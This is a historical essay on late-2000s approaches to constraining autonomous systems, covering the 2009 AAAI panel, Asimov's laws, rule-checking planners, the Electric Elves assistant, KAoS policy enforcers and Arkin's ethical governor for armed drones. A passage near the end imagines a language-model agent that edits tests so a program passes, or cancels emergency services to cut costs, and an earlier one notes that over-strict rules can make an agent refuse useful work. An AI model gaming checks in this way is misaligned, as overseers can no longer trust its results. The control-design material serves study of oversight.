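# Constraining the behaviour of autonomous systems: the policy options of the late 2000s

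## What was being asked in 2008 and 2009, and about which machines

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society of AI researchers, set up a panel to study how advances in the field might affect society in the long run. Among other things, AAAI asked the panel to consider the value of policies that might "constrain or bias the behaviors of autonomous and semiautonomous systems". An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions in a changing setting without a person directing each one. A semi-autonomous system chooses some actions itself and leaves the rest to a person. Engineers, lawyers, philosophers and armed forces were already working on such policies. Between about 2006 and 2011 they discussed rules inside the machine, separate checks on its actions, limits on its task, weighted or trained preferences, human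 control, proof and testing, liability law and professional codes, and treaties.

### The AAAI panel

The panel's charge grew out of worries about machines far more capable than any then in use. AAAI cited the statistician I. J. Good's idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers cleverer than themselves, and the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge's writings on a coming "singularity". It also cited Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules under which robots may not harm people, must obey them and must protect themselves, in that order of priority. The panel was to separate myth from real possibility, then consider responding with guidelines for research and policies on how the systems behave.

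Eric Horvitz, AAAI's president and a researcher at Microsoft, chaired the panel with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. Including the chairs, the panel had 25 members, nearly all of them established AI researchers, among them Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun. Wallach and Allen (2009), in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, remarked that nobody from the machine ethics community, the researchers trying to build moral reasoning into machines, attended the panel's meeting. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen belonged to that community, so they had an interest in the complaint, but it was fair, because machine ethics researchers were the obvious people to ask about the clause on constraining behaviour.

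The members split into three groups. David McAllester led one on "pace, concerns, control, guidelines", Milind Tambe one on the nature and timing of disruptive advances, and David Waltz one on ethical and legal challenges. After months of email and telephone discussion, they met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to agree on how to handle recombinant DNA. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), the interim report issued in August, limits the comparison. The biologists had met during a moratorium on experiments and faced an urgent problem, whereas AI scientists were often disappointed by their field's progress.

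The panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a singularity and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". McAllester's group even suggested outreach to explain to the public why scientists felt comfortable. The panelists also felt that more research would be valuable on understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex computational systems, to minimise surprises. The other two groups stayed closer to existing technology. One wanted machines that could explain their reasoning and hand control smoothly to a person and back. The other looked at who would be liable when an autonomous system's unforeseen behaviour caused losses, and named medical therapy and the targeting of weapons as decisions that such systems might one day make or advise on.

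The interim report contains little about the policies themselves. Horvitz and Selman recorded that participants reviewed efforts to develop principles for guiding the behaviour of autonomous systems, and compared some of that work to a formal version of Asimov's laws. They did not name the work, rank the approaches or recommend a policy. The word "guidelines" was also dropped from the title of McAllester's group. In a later memo, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) recalled that the panel had discussed how to specify and verify safe behaviour, and he pointed to logical theorem proving, decision theory and program verification as the tools for doing so. This was a reasonable research agenda, but it left open what a government, an army or a manufacturer should do in the meantime.

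The reassurance was not unanimous. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist who knew several of the panelists, wrote up a conversation with McAllester that summer in *The Singularity* (2009). By Fortnow's account, McAllester thought that computers could out-think humans within a couple of decades and would definitely do so eventually, through a machine that repeatedly improves itself. McAllester had chaired the group on control, but he took this possibility much more seriously than the summary of the group's views suggests. Bill Hibbard, in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (2010), accepted the panel's view that machines would go on serving humans, but objected that they would not necessarily serve all humans. On that view, the people who own the machines need constraining at least as much as the machines do.

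AAAI seems never to have published the panel's final report. The co-chairs held a public briefing in Pasadena on 15 July 2009, billed in the conference programme as highlights of the panel's deliberation (IJCAI, *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures*, 2009). The interim report followed in August. Horvitz and Selman's *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (2012) reprinted the text in a book on the singularity, with an abstract that still described the final report as not yet issued. In 2026 AAAI's page on the panel linked to the chairs' report and the briefing slides but to no later document. AAAI did publish a report in 2025, described in AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), but it came from a different presidential panel, of 24 researchers under Francesca Rossi. The 2009 panel's more direct successor is Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence,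 a programme of reports every five years. Horvitz proposed it because he thought the 2009 questions were too large for a single meeting.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman recalled a general sentiment in 2009 that developments needed careful study but no urgent action, and that the warnings came from outside the field and sounded over-hyped. By the time of the slides, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had begun to work. At least six of the 25 panelists (Horvitz, Selman, McAllester, Sheila McIlraith, Michael Wellman and Alan Mackworth) later signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Signing it is hard to reconcile with a programme of outreach about how comfortable scientists felt, though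 it is not a retraction, since the statement gives no date or probability.

### The machines people had in mind

The most useful vocabulary of the period came from Britain, in the same month as the interim report. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Autonomous Systems* (2009), written up from a round-table meeting of engineers, officials and academics, sorted machines into four grades by how much a person has to do with running them:

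- *controlled* systems, like an ordinary car, which a person runs wholly or in part;
- *supervised* systems, like a lathe working through a program, which follow instructions that an operator has set;
- *automatic* systems, like a lift, which perform a fixed job with nobody operating them;
- *autonomous* systems, which adapt, learn and "can make 'decisions'".

The Academy stressed that these are points on a continuum with no fixed boundary between them. Real weapons are also hard to place on the scale. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends a ship at close range against missiles and aircraft. According to the U.S. Navy, it searches, detects, evaluates, tracks, fires and then assesses whether it has made a kill, all "autonomously". Yet its function is fixed, so the Academy's scale classes it as automatic, like a lift. The scale combines how far a person is involved with whether the machine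 learns. A gun can pick its own targets without learning anything, and for someone in its line of fire, human involvement matters much more than learning. Phalanx in its automatic mode is therefore an autonomous system under the definition given at the start. Learning raises a separate problem, because a machine that goes on learning may no longer behave as it did when somebody inspected it.

Patriot, the US Army's ground-based missile system, can engage targets by itself while a crew watches, as Phalanx can. Crews flew the armed drones of the time, Predator and Reaper, over a satellite link, often from another continent, and a person decided on each missile. Much of the flying was automated, but as weapons the drones were controlled systems. They came into the argument because the obvious next step was to let the software make the crew's decisions as well.

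The evidence on driverless cars came from a series of contests that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had run since 2004. The Academy noted that a number of vehicles had completed long and complex courses, and judged that such cars were technologically closer than people might think. It was right about the driving, but it did not mention that robots of the period could not really see, a weakness Selman later stressed. Even Stanley, the car with which Thrun's Stanford team won the 2005 race, drove "blind", in Selman's word. A car can follow a rule against hitting children only if it can recognise a child, and many proposals of these years assumed, without saying so, that somebody else would solve that problem.

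The examples from medicine and care were gentler. The Academy expected European trials in 2010 of a semi-autonomous surgical system, in which the surgeon marks the area to treat and the machine chooses the best route to it. "Smart homes" for old or ill people would learn an occupant's habits and raise the alarm if the occupant did not get out of bed. Shopping centres in Japan already used robot babysitters to keep small children amused. The feared harms here were loneliness, deception and loss of privacy, which are much harder than collisions to define as forbidden actions.

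Some of the systems had no physical body. Horvitz's memo mentions high-speed trading programs, and the interim report describes malicious software that might one day learn about people from many sources and act on what it learned, though the chairs knew of no such case in 2009. Such software can copy itself and cross borders, and its maker may be a criminal who does not care about guidelines.

### Hard limits, biases, and where to put them

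AAAI did not explain what it meant by "constrain" as against "bias", but the pair marks a real difference. A hard limit removes an action from the choices open to the system, whatever the action would gain. A bias makes an action less likely without ruling it out, by means of a weight, a duty or a trained tendency. (The word has its engineering sense here, a lean in one direction, and nothing to do with prejudice.)

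Suppose the surgical machine above has to find a path to a tumour near an artery. Under a hard limit, the designers forbid any path that passes within a fixed distance of the artery. Under a bias, they count closeness to the artery against a path, along with its length and the tissue it would damage. For most patients the two machines will choose much the same route. But if the tumour lies right against the artery, the first machine finds no permitted path and stops, even if the patient will die without the operation. The second finds a path, possibly a dangerous one, because the benefit outweighs the penalty. Designers can make the penalty so heavy that it is hardly ever outweighed, and how closely the bias then resembles a hard limit depends on the exact weights. Still, the choice in principle is between a machine that is sometimes too rigid to be useful and one that a person or an unusual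 situation can lead to take a dangerous path.

A separate choice is whether to place the limit on the machine or on the people who make or use it. A governor on a lorry's engine limits its speed even when nobody is watching, until the owner removes it. A road speed limit, enforced by the police and the courts, requires no change to the engine, but it restrains only drivers whom the law can reach and who mind being caught. A legislature can combine the two by requiring every lorry to have a governor. AAAI's charge covered both makers and machines, since guidelines for research apply to the makers and policies on behaviour apply to the systems, but it did not specify how the two should fit together.

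In his slides, Selman argued for built-in constraints. He thought that AI researchers could agree on a ban on autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the underlying technologies would be far harder, because face recognition already existed and driverless cars and trading systems needed autonomy anyway. He found it more promising to add safeguards that keep a system's behaviour within acceptable boundaries, either as provable constraints or as separate AI modules that monitor the running system. His point about the underlying technologies is strong, but it gives less support to his conclusion, because a state or company that wants a lethal drone will not install the safeguards unless something outside the machine forces it to.

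### Four questions for every option

These machines differ too much for a single standard of safety to work for comparing the options. The same four questions apply to every option: what does it prevent, how much less useful does it make the machine, how can anyone check it, and what happens when it is wrong?

It is easy to overstate what an option prevents. A rule that keeps Phalanx from firing at slow aircraft would protect some airliners, but would not stop a sailor from switching it on in the wrong waters. It helps to specify the harm and its cause, whether that is an error by the machine, a deliberate act by its owner or an outsider who has broken into the system.

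The engineers worried that limits would make autonomous systems less useful. Horvitz argued in his memo that slow adoption of AI in healthcare and transport was already causing deaths, and he expected the harm from such delays to keep outweighing the concerns that some had raised about the technology. The Academy similarly complained that people compare autonomous systems with perfection rather than with the systems they would replace. If a driverless car crashes less often than a human driver, a limit that keeps it off the road leads to more deaths. This reasoning is sound, but it depends on accident rates, and by 2009 driverless cars had not driven nearly far enough to establish them.

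The AAAI panel's only definite request was about verification. A limit that nobody can verify is only as reliable as whoever promised it. The Academy also asked how to verify the surgical machine and how to assess the rules by which it decides. Verification is harder in more open settings. An inspector can list most of the situations a lift will ever meet, but a car in a city will eventually meet one that nobody listed.

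Every limit on an autonomous system will at some point either let a harm through or block an action that somebody badly needed. The Academy raised this dilemma when it asked whether engineers should ever build systems that a human operator cannot shut down, and it did not treat the answer as obvious. All technologies fail, which is a reason to have an off switch. But people panic under stress, and some mean harm, so an operator may shut down a system that should have been left running.

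## Rules built into the system's own planning

An off switch helps only if somebody reaches it in time. A designer can instead write hard limits into the software that selects the machine's actions, to try to keep it from choosing harmful ones. Isaac Asimov imagined such limits in 1940, and they still dominated popular discussion when the AAAI panel met. Singer (2009) complained in *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* that people always seemed to bring up Asimov's laws when discussing robots and ethics.

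### Asimov's laws as instructions

Asimov worked out the laws with his editor, John W. Campbell, and first published them in the story "Runaround" in 1942. The First Law forbids a robot to harm people or, "through inaction", to let them come to harm. It outranks the Second, on obedience, which outranks the Third, on self-protection. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) treats the stories as tests of an engineering design for controlling semi-autonomous machines. In most of them the design fails, as Asimov intended. He wrote that he kept finding plots in the ambiguity of the laws' 61 words.

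One of Asimov's fictional robots can read minds. It counts hurt feelings as harm, so it obeys the First Law by telling people what they want to hear when the truth would hurt them. A programmer could prevent these lies by limiting "harm" to physical injury, but the robot would then be free to torment people emotionally. Clarke noted that makers could also define "human" by skin colour or accent, and a robot built that way could attack everybody else without breaking any of the laws.

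The clause about inaction sets no limit on what a machine must do, because someone somewhere is always about to come to harm. Weld and Etzioni pointed out in *The First Law of Robotics* (1994) that a machine that followed the clause strictly might refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

Orders cause trouble too. In "Runaround", as Robohub's *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines* summarises the plot, two men send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a place where gas could damage it. Speedy retreats from the gas until the threat recedes, then the order pulls it back, so it goes round in circles. The laws rank obedience above self-protection, but the men gave the order casually and the makers had strengthened self-protection in this expensive model, so the two laws balance at a certain distance from the selenium. Laws that Asimov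 wrote as hard limits therefore work as biases in the story. The men break the deadlock by putting themselves in danger, which brings in the First Law. They would have had no such way out if they had given Speedy opposite orders, because the laws include no rule for choosing which person to obey.

### Rules that a planner can check

A small body of research fits the panel chairs' comparison with Asimov's laws, and several panelists knew it first-hand. David McAllester had helped develop the planning methods that Weld and Etzioni built on. Milind Tambe and Barbara Grosz had worked on applying the laws to teams of people and software.

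Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, argued in a paper subtitled "a call to arms" that society would reject autonomous agents unless somebody found a credible way to make them safe. In one of their everyday examples, a road robot fills a pothole as ordered but leaves its steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. In another, a "softbot", or software robot, told to bring disk use below 90 per cent deletes irreplaceable documents to do it.

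Both machines are planners. A planner starts with a description of the world, a goal and a list of actions, including what must be true before each action and what the action changes. It then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to the goal. Anything the goal leaves out, such as a clear road or a saved document, does not affect the search.

Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent a score for every possible state of the world, so that it could weigh damage against success. But the agent would then have to look for the best plan instead of any adequate one, and in the worst case it would have to compare them all. Making it prove each action harmless before acting was also too slow. They settled for a short list of conditions, of two kinds:

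- *Dont-disturb* conditions must survive every step. If such a condition is true of some file when the order arrives, it must still be true of that file after each action in the plan.
- *Restore* conditions may lapse while the agent works, but must be true again when it finishes. An agent that has unpacked a compressed file to read it, for example, must compress it again.

A dont-disturb condition outranks the user's order, so an agent must refuse to free disk space if it can do so only by destroying valuable files. The order outranks a restore condition, because the user presumably still wants the task done even if the agent cannot tidy up afterwards.

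The agent is responsible only for damage it causes. If the rule is to keep somebody's files private and one of them is already open to everyone, the agent may leave it open. An advantage of this limit is that a user can write any number of dont-disturb conditions without contradiction, since an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. Asimov's laws lack this property because they also forbid allowing harm through inaction, a clause Weld and Etzioni left out of their working system.

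Their disk example shows the method at work. The user's rule is that every file must either still exist on the disk or have a copy on tape:

dont-disturb( written.to.tape(f) or isa(f, file) )

The letter *f* stands for any file. The disk is too full, and one of its files, a document called paper.tex, has no copy on tape.

1. The planner looks for an action that frees space and finds the command that deletes paper.tex.
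2. Before adding the command to the plan, it compares each of the command's effects with each rule. Deletion makes "paper.tex is a file" false. The rule can then hold only through its other half, so the test returns the circumstance in which deletion does harm: paper.tex is not on tape.
3. The planner checks whether the effect was already true at the start, in which case the action changes nothing and may go ahead. Weld and Etzioni called this *disavowing* the threat. It fails here, because the file exists.
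4. It checks whether the effect happens only under some condition that it could prevent. Moving a file, for instance, may destroy another file only if the destination already holds one of the same name, and the planner could make sure that it does not. This is *confronting* the threat. It fails too, because deletion is unconditional.
5. It tries to *evade* the threat by making the other half of the rule true. It adds a new subgoal, that paper.tex be on tape, and plans to copy the file before deleting it.
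6. If there is no tape drive, it must *refuse* the deletion and look for another way to free space. If there is no other way, it refuses the order.

The test is quick, and its running time grows with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the rule. Refusing an action can add much more time, since a planner that has lost the easy route may search far longer for another, or never stop searching. To tidy up, the agent first makes a safe plan, then adds a clean-up goal for each mess and drops the goals it cannot meet. But if it has picked an action whose mess is permanent, it does not go back to look for a cleaner one. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they investigated, which they explained by saying that people can undo most actions on a computer or in a kitchen.

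The rule about tape protects less than the user probably wanted. The agent could replace paper.tex with an empty file of the same name, because paper.tex would still be a file. A year-old copy on tape would also satisfy the rule. The user can close each gap by adding a clause, but only after noticing the gap.

The guarantee also rests on strong assumptions. The agent must know everything relevant about the starting state, nothing else may change the world while it works, and every action must have exactly its listed effects. Weld and Etzioni stated these assumptions and did not claim to have found the right way to formalise harm. They ended by asking how to relax the assumptions, and whether an agent could make trade-offs without the computationally demanding scoring they had avoided. One of their examples was making an omelette, which requires breaking some eggs, but a rule against breaking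 eggs does not specify how many may be broken.

### An office assistant that had to guess

The most practical reply came from the University of Southern California, where researchers had handed their diaries to software agents. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) described the system, called Electric Elves. Each user had an agent named Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Friday tracked its user's whereabouts, rescheduled meetings, offered its user as a speaker for the group's research meetings and ordered lunch. It often lacked reliable information about where the user was or what the user wanted, so it repeatedly had to decide whether to act alone or ask.

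The first version learned these decisions from examples. Friday recorded what its user chose in various situations, and whether the user wanted such choices made automatically in future. From these records it derived one set of rules for what to do and another for when to ask. Early tests went well. Then the designers found that when Friday had asked a question it would wait for ever, while colleagues sat in a meeting room with no idea whether its user was coming. They added a time limit, after which Friday acted on its own if its user had not replied within five minutes. Running day and night, this version produced some memorable failures:

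- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the director of his division, having drawn too broad a lesson from its examples.
- David Pynadath's Friday cancelled the whole group's weekly research meeting, because the five minutes ran out and it chose wrongly.
- Another Friday delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he did not want to give.

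The 50 delays are the most instructive of these because Friday was applying its learned rule correctly. A five-minute delay is reasonable, but repeating it was a nuisance. A check that looked at one delay at a time would have found nothing wrong.

The team rebuilt Friday around a Markov decision process, a model that lists the situations an agent may meet, the actions available in each, the probability of each outcome, and the rewards and penalties. From the model the agent computes a policy, which gives the best action for every situation, taking later consequences into account. The model for a single meeting had 2,800 situations. It penalised Friday for keeping colleagues waiting, for moving the meeting and for disturbing its user, with a larger penalty for a phone message than for a box on the screen. The designers set an infinite penalty for rescheduling the same meeting a fourth time,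 which turned a bias against rescheduling into a hard limit.

Most of the improvement probably came from this weighing of costs, not from rules. But users still wanted guarantees. They knew things about their own habits that the designers did not, and few could have expressed that knowledge as probabilities and rewards. So the team gave them a simple tool for writing constraints, and Pynadath and Tambe presented the result as an answer to Weld and Etzioni's call. A user could forbid a situation, forbid an action in a given situation, or require either one. Some users forbade Friday from moving any meeting to lunchtime. Others required it to ask them whenever they were in their offices at meeting time, because they knew they would answer.

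A constraint applies to the whole future course of the policy. The probability that Friday ever reaches a situation must be exactly zero if the user forbids it and exactly one if the user requires it. Requiring a situation partly restores Asimov's clause about inaction, but in a manageable form, since the agent has to bring about one named outcome rather than prevent all harm.

These conditions also restrict earlier steps in the plan, sometimes much earlier ones. One constraint in the tool required Friday to hand the decision to its user five minutes before a meeting if it had already told his colleagues whether he was coming. Suppose the same user also forbids Friday to interrupt him while he is with the director. Each rule is sensible, but together they can forbid every action. If he is with the director five minutes before the meeting, and Friday has already told his colleagues that he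 will attend, Friday may not ask him or do anything else, including wait. This situation is therefore forbidden, and Friday must avoid any earlier action that could lead to it. It may not tell the colleagues that he is coming if there is any chance that the director will detain him.

No user could work this out by hand for 2,800 situations. But a zero-probability rule is severe. It prohibits any action that might cause the forbidden outcome, even if the chance is only one in a thousand. The prohibitions can run back to the start and leave the agent no permitted plan. Clarke had found the same problem in Asimov's fiction, where a robot often cannot act without some risk to a person and has to judge how much risk to accept. In Asimov's first robot story, Robbie snatches a girl out of the path of a tractor so fast that it knocks the breath out of her. A zero-probability rule against hurting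 her would have prevented the rescue. A designer can avoid this paralysis by leaving very unlikely outcomes out of the model, but then the guarantee covers only the outcomes that remain.

The researchers proved that their algorithm finds the best policy among those that satisfy the constraints. The proof applies to the model, which was rough. Friday estimated whether its user would be on time mainly from the user's location, and it treated any answer the user gave as correct. Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Scerri and colleagues reported that the rebuilt Friday consistently made sensible decisions about when to act alone. That assessment came largely from the people who had built it, though they also had to deal with its mistakes and kept it running.

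Tambe later returned to the laws with Grosz and others in *Asimovian Multiagents* (Schurr, Varakantham, Bowring and colleagues, 2006), which applied the First and Second Laws to teams of people and agents. They had to restate "harm" in concrete terms for each system they built. They also concentrated on agents that lack perfect information, which in their scheme must detect and handle their own uncertainty while still keeping to the laws. This partly relaxed the assumption of complete knowledge, but it did not shorten the list of harms that somebody has to write down.

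### Who writes the list

Anybody who can read the notation of these rules can see what the system may not do, which is true of few other limits on autonomous systems. The check happens before the system acts and needs no human attention at the time. Such rules are probably the best option for a narrow job in a well-understood setting, such as managing files. The loss of usefulness is also visible, because the system refuses openly when it finds no permitted plan.

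A drawback of this approach is that someone has to write the list of rules. The Electric Elves team wrote its limit on rescheduling after the 50 delays. A user could have forbidden Friday to cancel meetings with the director, but only by thinking of the rule before Friday cancelled one. Safety engineers often work this way, adding rules after each accident. The method suits diaries, where a cancelled meeting does little lasting damage, much better than it suits a surgical machine or a weapon, where the first accident may kill someone.

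An agent must also foresee the effects of its actions and recognise the things its rules mention. Weld and Etzioni's planner could protect paper.tex because "delete" came with a complete list of effects. Nobody can write such a list for "drive through the junction" or "fire". Robots of the period also couldn't reliably tell what was in front of them. Robin Murphy, a specialist in rescue robots, gave an example in *Beyond Asimov*, on the website of CRASAR, a centre for robot-assisted rescue. A researcher had told the press that a robot obeyed the First Law because it could avoid people, but the robot was avoiding sources of heat. It would presumably have avoided a radiator too, and might have run into a person whose coat hid their body heat. In 2009 Murphy and David Woods proposed an alternative set of laws, addressed partly to the people who deploy robots.

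These rules guard against the machine's errors in cases that somebody foresaw, and they depend on people wanting them to work. Like other built-in safeguards, they do not stop an owner who intends harm, and a user who finds a constraint inconvenient can delete it.

Researchers kept developing the approach. *Safety and Security in Multiagent Systems* reprinted Weld and Etzioni's call to arms in 2009, when it had gone fifteen years without a full answer. Diana Gordon had meanwhile studied agents that keep learning, whose designers must also prove that a rule still holds after the agent has learned. *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, by Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, describes planners that choose under uncertainty, as Friday did, while respecting constraints that express an ethical theory. It adds the idea of a moral community, the set of beings whose interests the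 agent has to consider. The idea is useful, but a person still has to decide who belongs to the community, just as someone had to decide who counted as "human" in Asimov's laws.

Today's software agents, which run on language models, have changed the problem but not removed it. Schneier on Security's *AIs as Modern Genies* compares them to the genies of folklore, which grant wishes in ways the wisher never wanted. These agents hold real credentials, send email, move money and pursue a goal through many steps without checking back. An agent told to cut a company's costs might cancel an essential emergency service, and one told to make a program pass its tests might edit the tests. Both examples show the same problem as the softbot and the full disk, with much more at stake.

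Anyone who has read those two examples can write rules that the agent must not cancel emergency services and must not edit tests. But the second rule still lets the agent write a program that answers the tested questions correctly and fails on everything else, much as the tape rule lets the softbot leave an empty file behind. A modern agent has one large advantage over Friday. It has learned from an enormous amount of human writing what people usually mind, so its owner need not explain that emergency services matter. Relying on that knowledge makes the list of rules much shorter, but it gives up the exactness that made Weld and Etzioni's rules attractive, because an instruction in plain English has no fixed set of effects to compare it with, and an agent that has understood a rule may still not follow it.

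## A separate component that checks each action before it happens

If an agent might not follow its rules, its owner can enforce them from outside. The agent proposes an action, a separate component checks the proposal against a set of rules, and only permitted actions go through. The agent does not have to understand the rules or even contain them. Ordinary operating systems already worked this way, for example when they blocked one user's program from opening another user's files. In the 2000s researchers applied the idea to software agents and then to armed robots, where it was much harder to make work.

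### Permissions for software agents

KAoS was a set of services for governing software agents, built at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida with money from DARPA and NASA. In *Representation and Reasoning for DAML-Based Policy and Domain Services in KAoS* (2003), Bradshaw, Uszok and colleagues contrasted KAoS with Weld and Etzioni's planner, which had to account for the rules as it planned. They wanted to govern agents that other people had written, including buggy and malicious ones, whether or not those agents cooperated. They thanked Milind Tambe and Sheila McIlraith, who both later joined the AAAI panel, for contributing to the work.

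A KAoS policy is either an authorisation, which permits or forbids some kind of action, or an obligation, which requires an action or waives the requirement. An administrator writes the policy with a graphical tool and can change it while the agents are running. A central service compares it with the policies already in force and sends it to *guards*, programs that run alongside the agents. The guards switch on *enforcers*, pieces of code that each intercept one kind of action. When an agent tries to send a message, for example, the enforcer checks whether the policies authorise it and blocks it if they do not.

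Administrators also choose whether agents may take actions that no policy mentions. Bradshaw and colleagues called the setting that allows such actions a "democracy" and the one that forbids them a "tyranny".

Their worked example comes from an experiment that modelled a multinational military operation. A fictional country, Arabello, joins a coalition hunting a hostile submarine.

1. The coalition has chosen the democratic default.
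2. Arabello's headquarters forbids all its agents to send messages to anyone outside.
3. Arabello's administrators then allow one agent, which handles data from underwater sensors, to send reports to coalition members. A filter must first confirm that the report concerns an enemy submarine and not, say, one of Arabello's own ships. They give this permission a higher priority than the ban.

The ban and the permission conflict, so KAoS keeps the one with the higher priority, here the permission, and narrows the other as little as it can. The ban becomes three narrower bans. Arabello's other agents still may not send anything outside, the sensor agent may not write to anyone outside the coalition, and it may not send coalition members anything that the filter rejects. Resolving the conflict took a fraction of a second on a desktop computer of the time.

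Conflicting rules could leave Friday, the office assistant, with no permitted action. Priorities avoid that deadlock but create a weakness. *KAoS Policy and Domain Services* (Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2003) explains that KAoS ranked policies by number and date, so that higher and more recent ones prevailed. Anybody with access to the policy tool could therefore override an old safety rule by writing a new permission with a higher number. The tool showed the administrator the result and asked for approval, so this was unlikely to happen by accident, but KAoS did little to protect people from an administrator who did it deliberately.

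Obligations were harder to enforce, because an enforcer can block a message but cannot make an agent write one. If an agent must report to its supervisor every five minutes, the enforcer can only watch for the report and respond if it is missing, perhaps by cutting the agent's permissions. Bradshaw and colleagues also described an *enabler*, which asks the agent for its status every five minutes and files the report itself. That works for status reports, but few duties are so easy for another component to carry out.

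The strength of a prohibition depends on where the enforcer is installed. An enforcer built into the operating system, or into the software layer that runs the agents, covers every program there, whoever wrote it. Some KAoS enforcers instead required programmers to replace a component in their own agents. Agents without the replacement were not covered, and the other agents' owners could only respond by giving them very few permissions.

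KAoS had a great advantage because most of the facts it needed were already in the computer. The sender and destination of a message are data, and only the submarine filter had to judge what a message was about. By contrast, a component that checks a missile's actions has to work out what the missile will hit.

### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, worked on that problem with funding from the US Army. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a design and a prototype that they ran in simulation. The governor is a software component that checks each proposed use of lethal force and blocks those that break its coded rules. They named it after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe limits.

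In Arkin's design, a behavioural controller reads the robot's sensors and proposes a response. A governor sits between the controller and the actuators, the parts that move the robot and release its weapons. It forces what Arkin and colleagues called "a second opinion" on any lethal response before the actuators carry it out.

The rules come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, a force's own orders on when and how it may fight, which are usually narrower than the law. The governor stores each rule as a *constraint*, a record with these fields:

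- its type, either a prohibition or an obligation;
- its origin, in the laws of war or the rules of engagement;
- whether it is active on this mission, a setting that also lets an operator override it;
- a short and a full description, from which a person can learn why the governor blocked an attack;
- a classification by legal principle, which the governor uses to put the rules in order;
- a logical form, which states the conditions that trigger the rule.

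Two of those legal principles are central to the dispute over the governor. Discrimination means telling lawful targets from civilians and others whom nobody may attack. Proportionality means that the expected civilian harm may not be excessive for the military gain. One of the prototype's constraints protects cultural property, and its logical form is short:

TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

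If both parts are true, the prohibition applies.

The laws of war, which seldom change, go into a long-term memory that nobody can alter without permission from two people. The rules for a particular mission go into a short-term memory. In this scheme, the laws of war only prohibit actions and any obligation to attack comes from the rules of engagement, so the governor never treats a killing as required by law.

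Before the governor checks an attack, someone must have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and there must be a military need. The governor then runs its tests in a fixed order.

1. *Sufficient discrimination.* The sensors and the software that interprets them must supply a label for the target, such as "combatant", and a figure for how certain the label is. The figure must exceed a threshold that people set before the mission. If it falls short, the robot may move to get a better look.
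2. *No prohibition.* Every active prohibition must be false, and a single true one stops the attack. If an identified enemy has surrendered or is wounded, the robot is to treat that person as a non-combatant and call friendly forces to take a prisoner.
3. *At least one obligation.* Some active rule must require the attack. If none does, the robot holds its fire and continues the mission.
4. *An acceptable way to attack.* The governor searches for a weapon and a release position that would destroy the target without too much other damage.

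If the attack fails a test, the governor blocks it and reports which constraints were responsible, so that the robot or its commander can make another plan. The third test is well designed because, like the "tyranny" setting in KAoS, it prevents the robot from firing in situations that the rules do not mention. However, it protects people only if the obligations are narrow, and one obligation in the prototype simply required the robot to engage enemy convoys.

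The search begins with the most effective weapon. For each position from which that weapon would destroy the target, the governor first discards any that would break a prohibition. It then estimates the "carnage", which covers damage to buildings and casualties among civilians, enemies and friendly troops, and keeps the position with the lowest figure. If even that figure is too high, it tries a less effective weapon. The prohibitions are thus hard limits, and the estimate of carnage is a bias that steers the choice among the options left over. A table decides how much damage is too much:

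| Military necessity of the target | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 (highest) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

Arkin and colleagues stressed that these values were hypothetical. The structure still matters, because whoever gives a target its number also decides how much harm to civilians the machine may cause. At level 5 the table sets no limit on that harm, although the prohibitions, such as the one on hitting hospitals, still apply.

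### A funeral and a convoy

Both published tests involve a simulated drone that hunts enemy forces along a set route. It may attack only inside two "kill zones", and it carries four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound guided bombs. The researchers set its controller to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop. They expected a real system to have ethical limits in its controller as well.

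In the first scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The controller orders an attack. The governor collects evidence that the target is inside a kill zone, is sufficiently discriminated, is a gathering of troops, and is close to a cultural landmark. The prototype counts a cemetery as a landmark, so the rule on cultural property applies and the governor suppresses the attack.

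The outcome is humane, but it depends on where the soldiers were, because nothing in the listed evidence represents a funeral or the mourners. If the same soldiers had buried their dead in an open field inside the kill zone, this rule would not have protected them or any relatives beside them.

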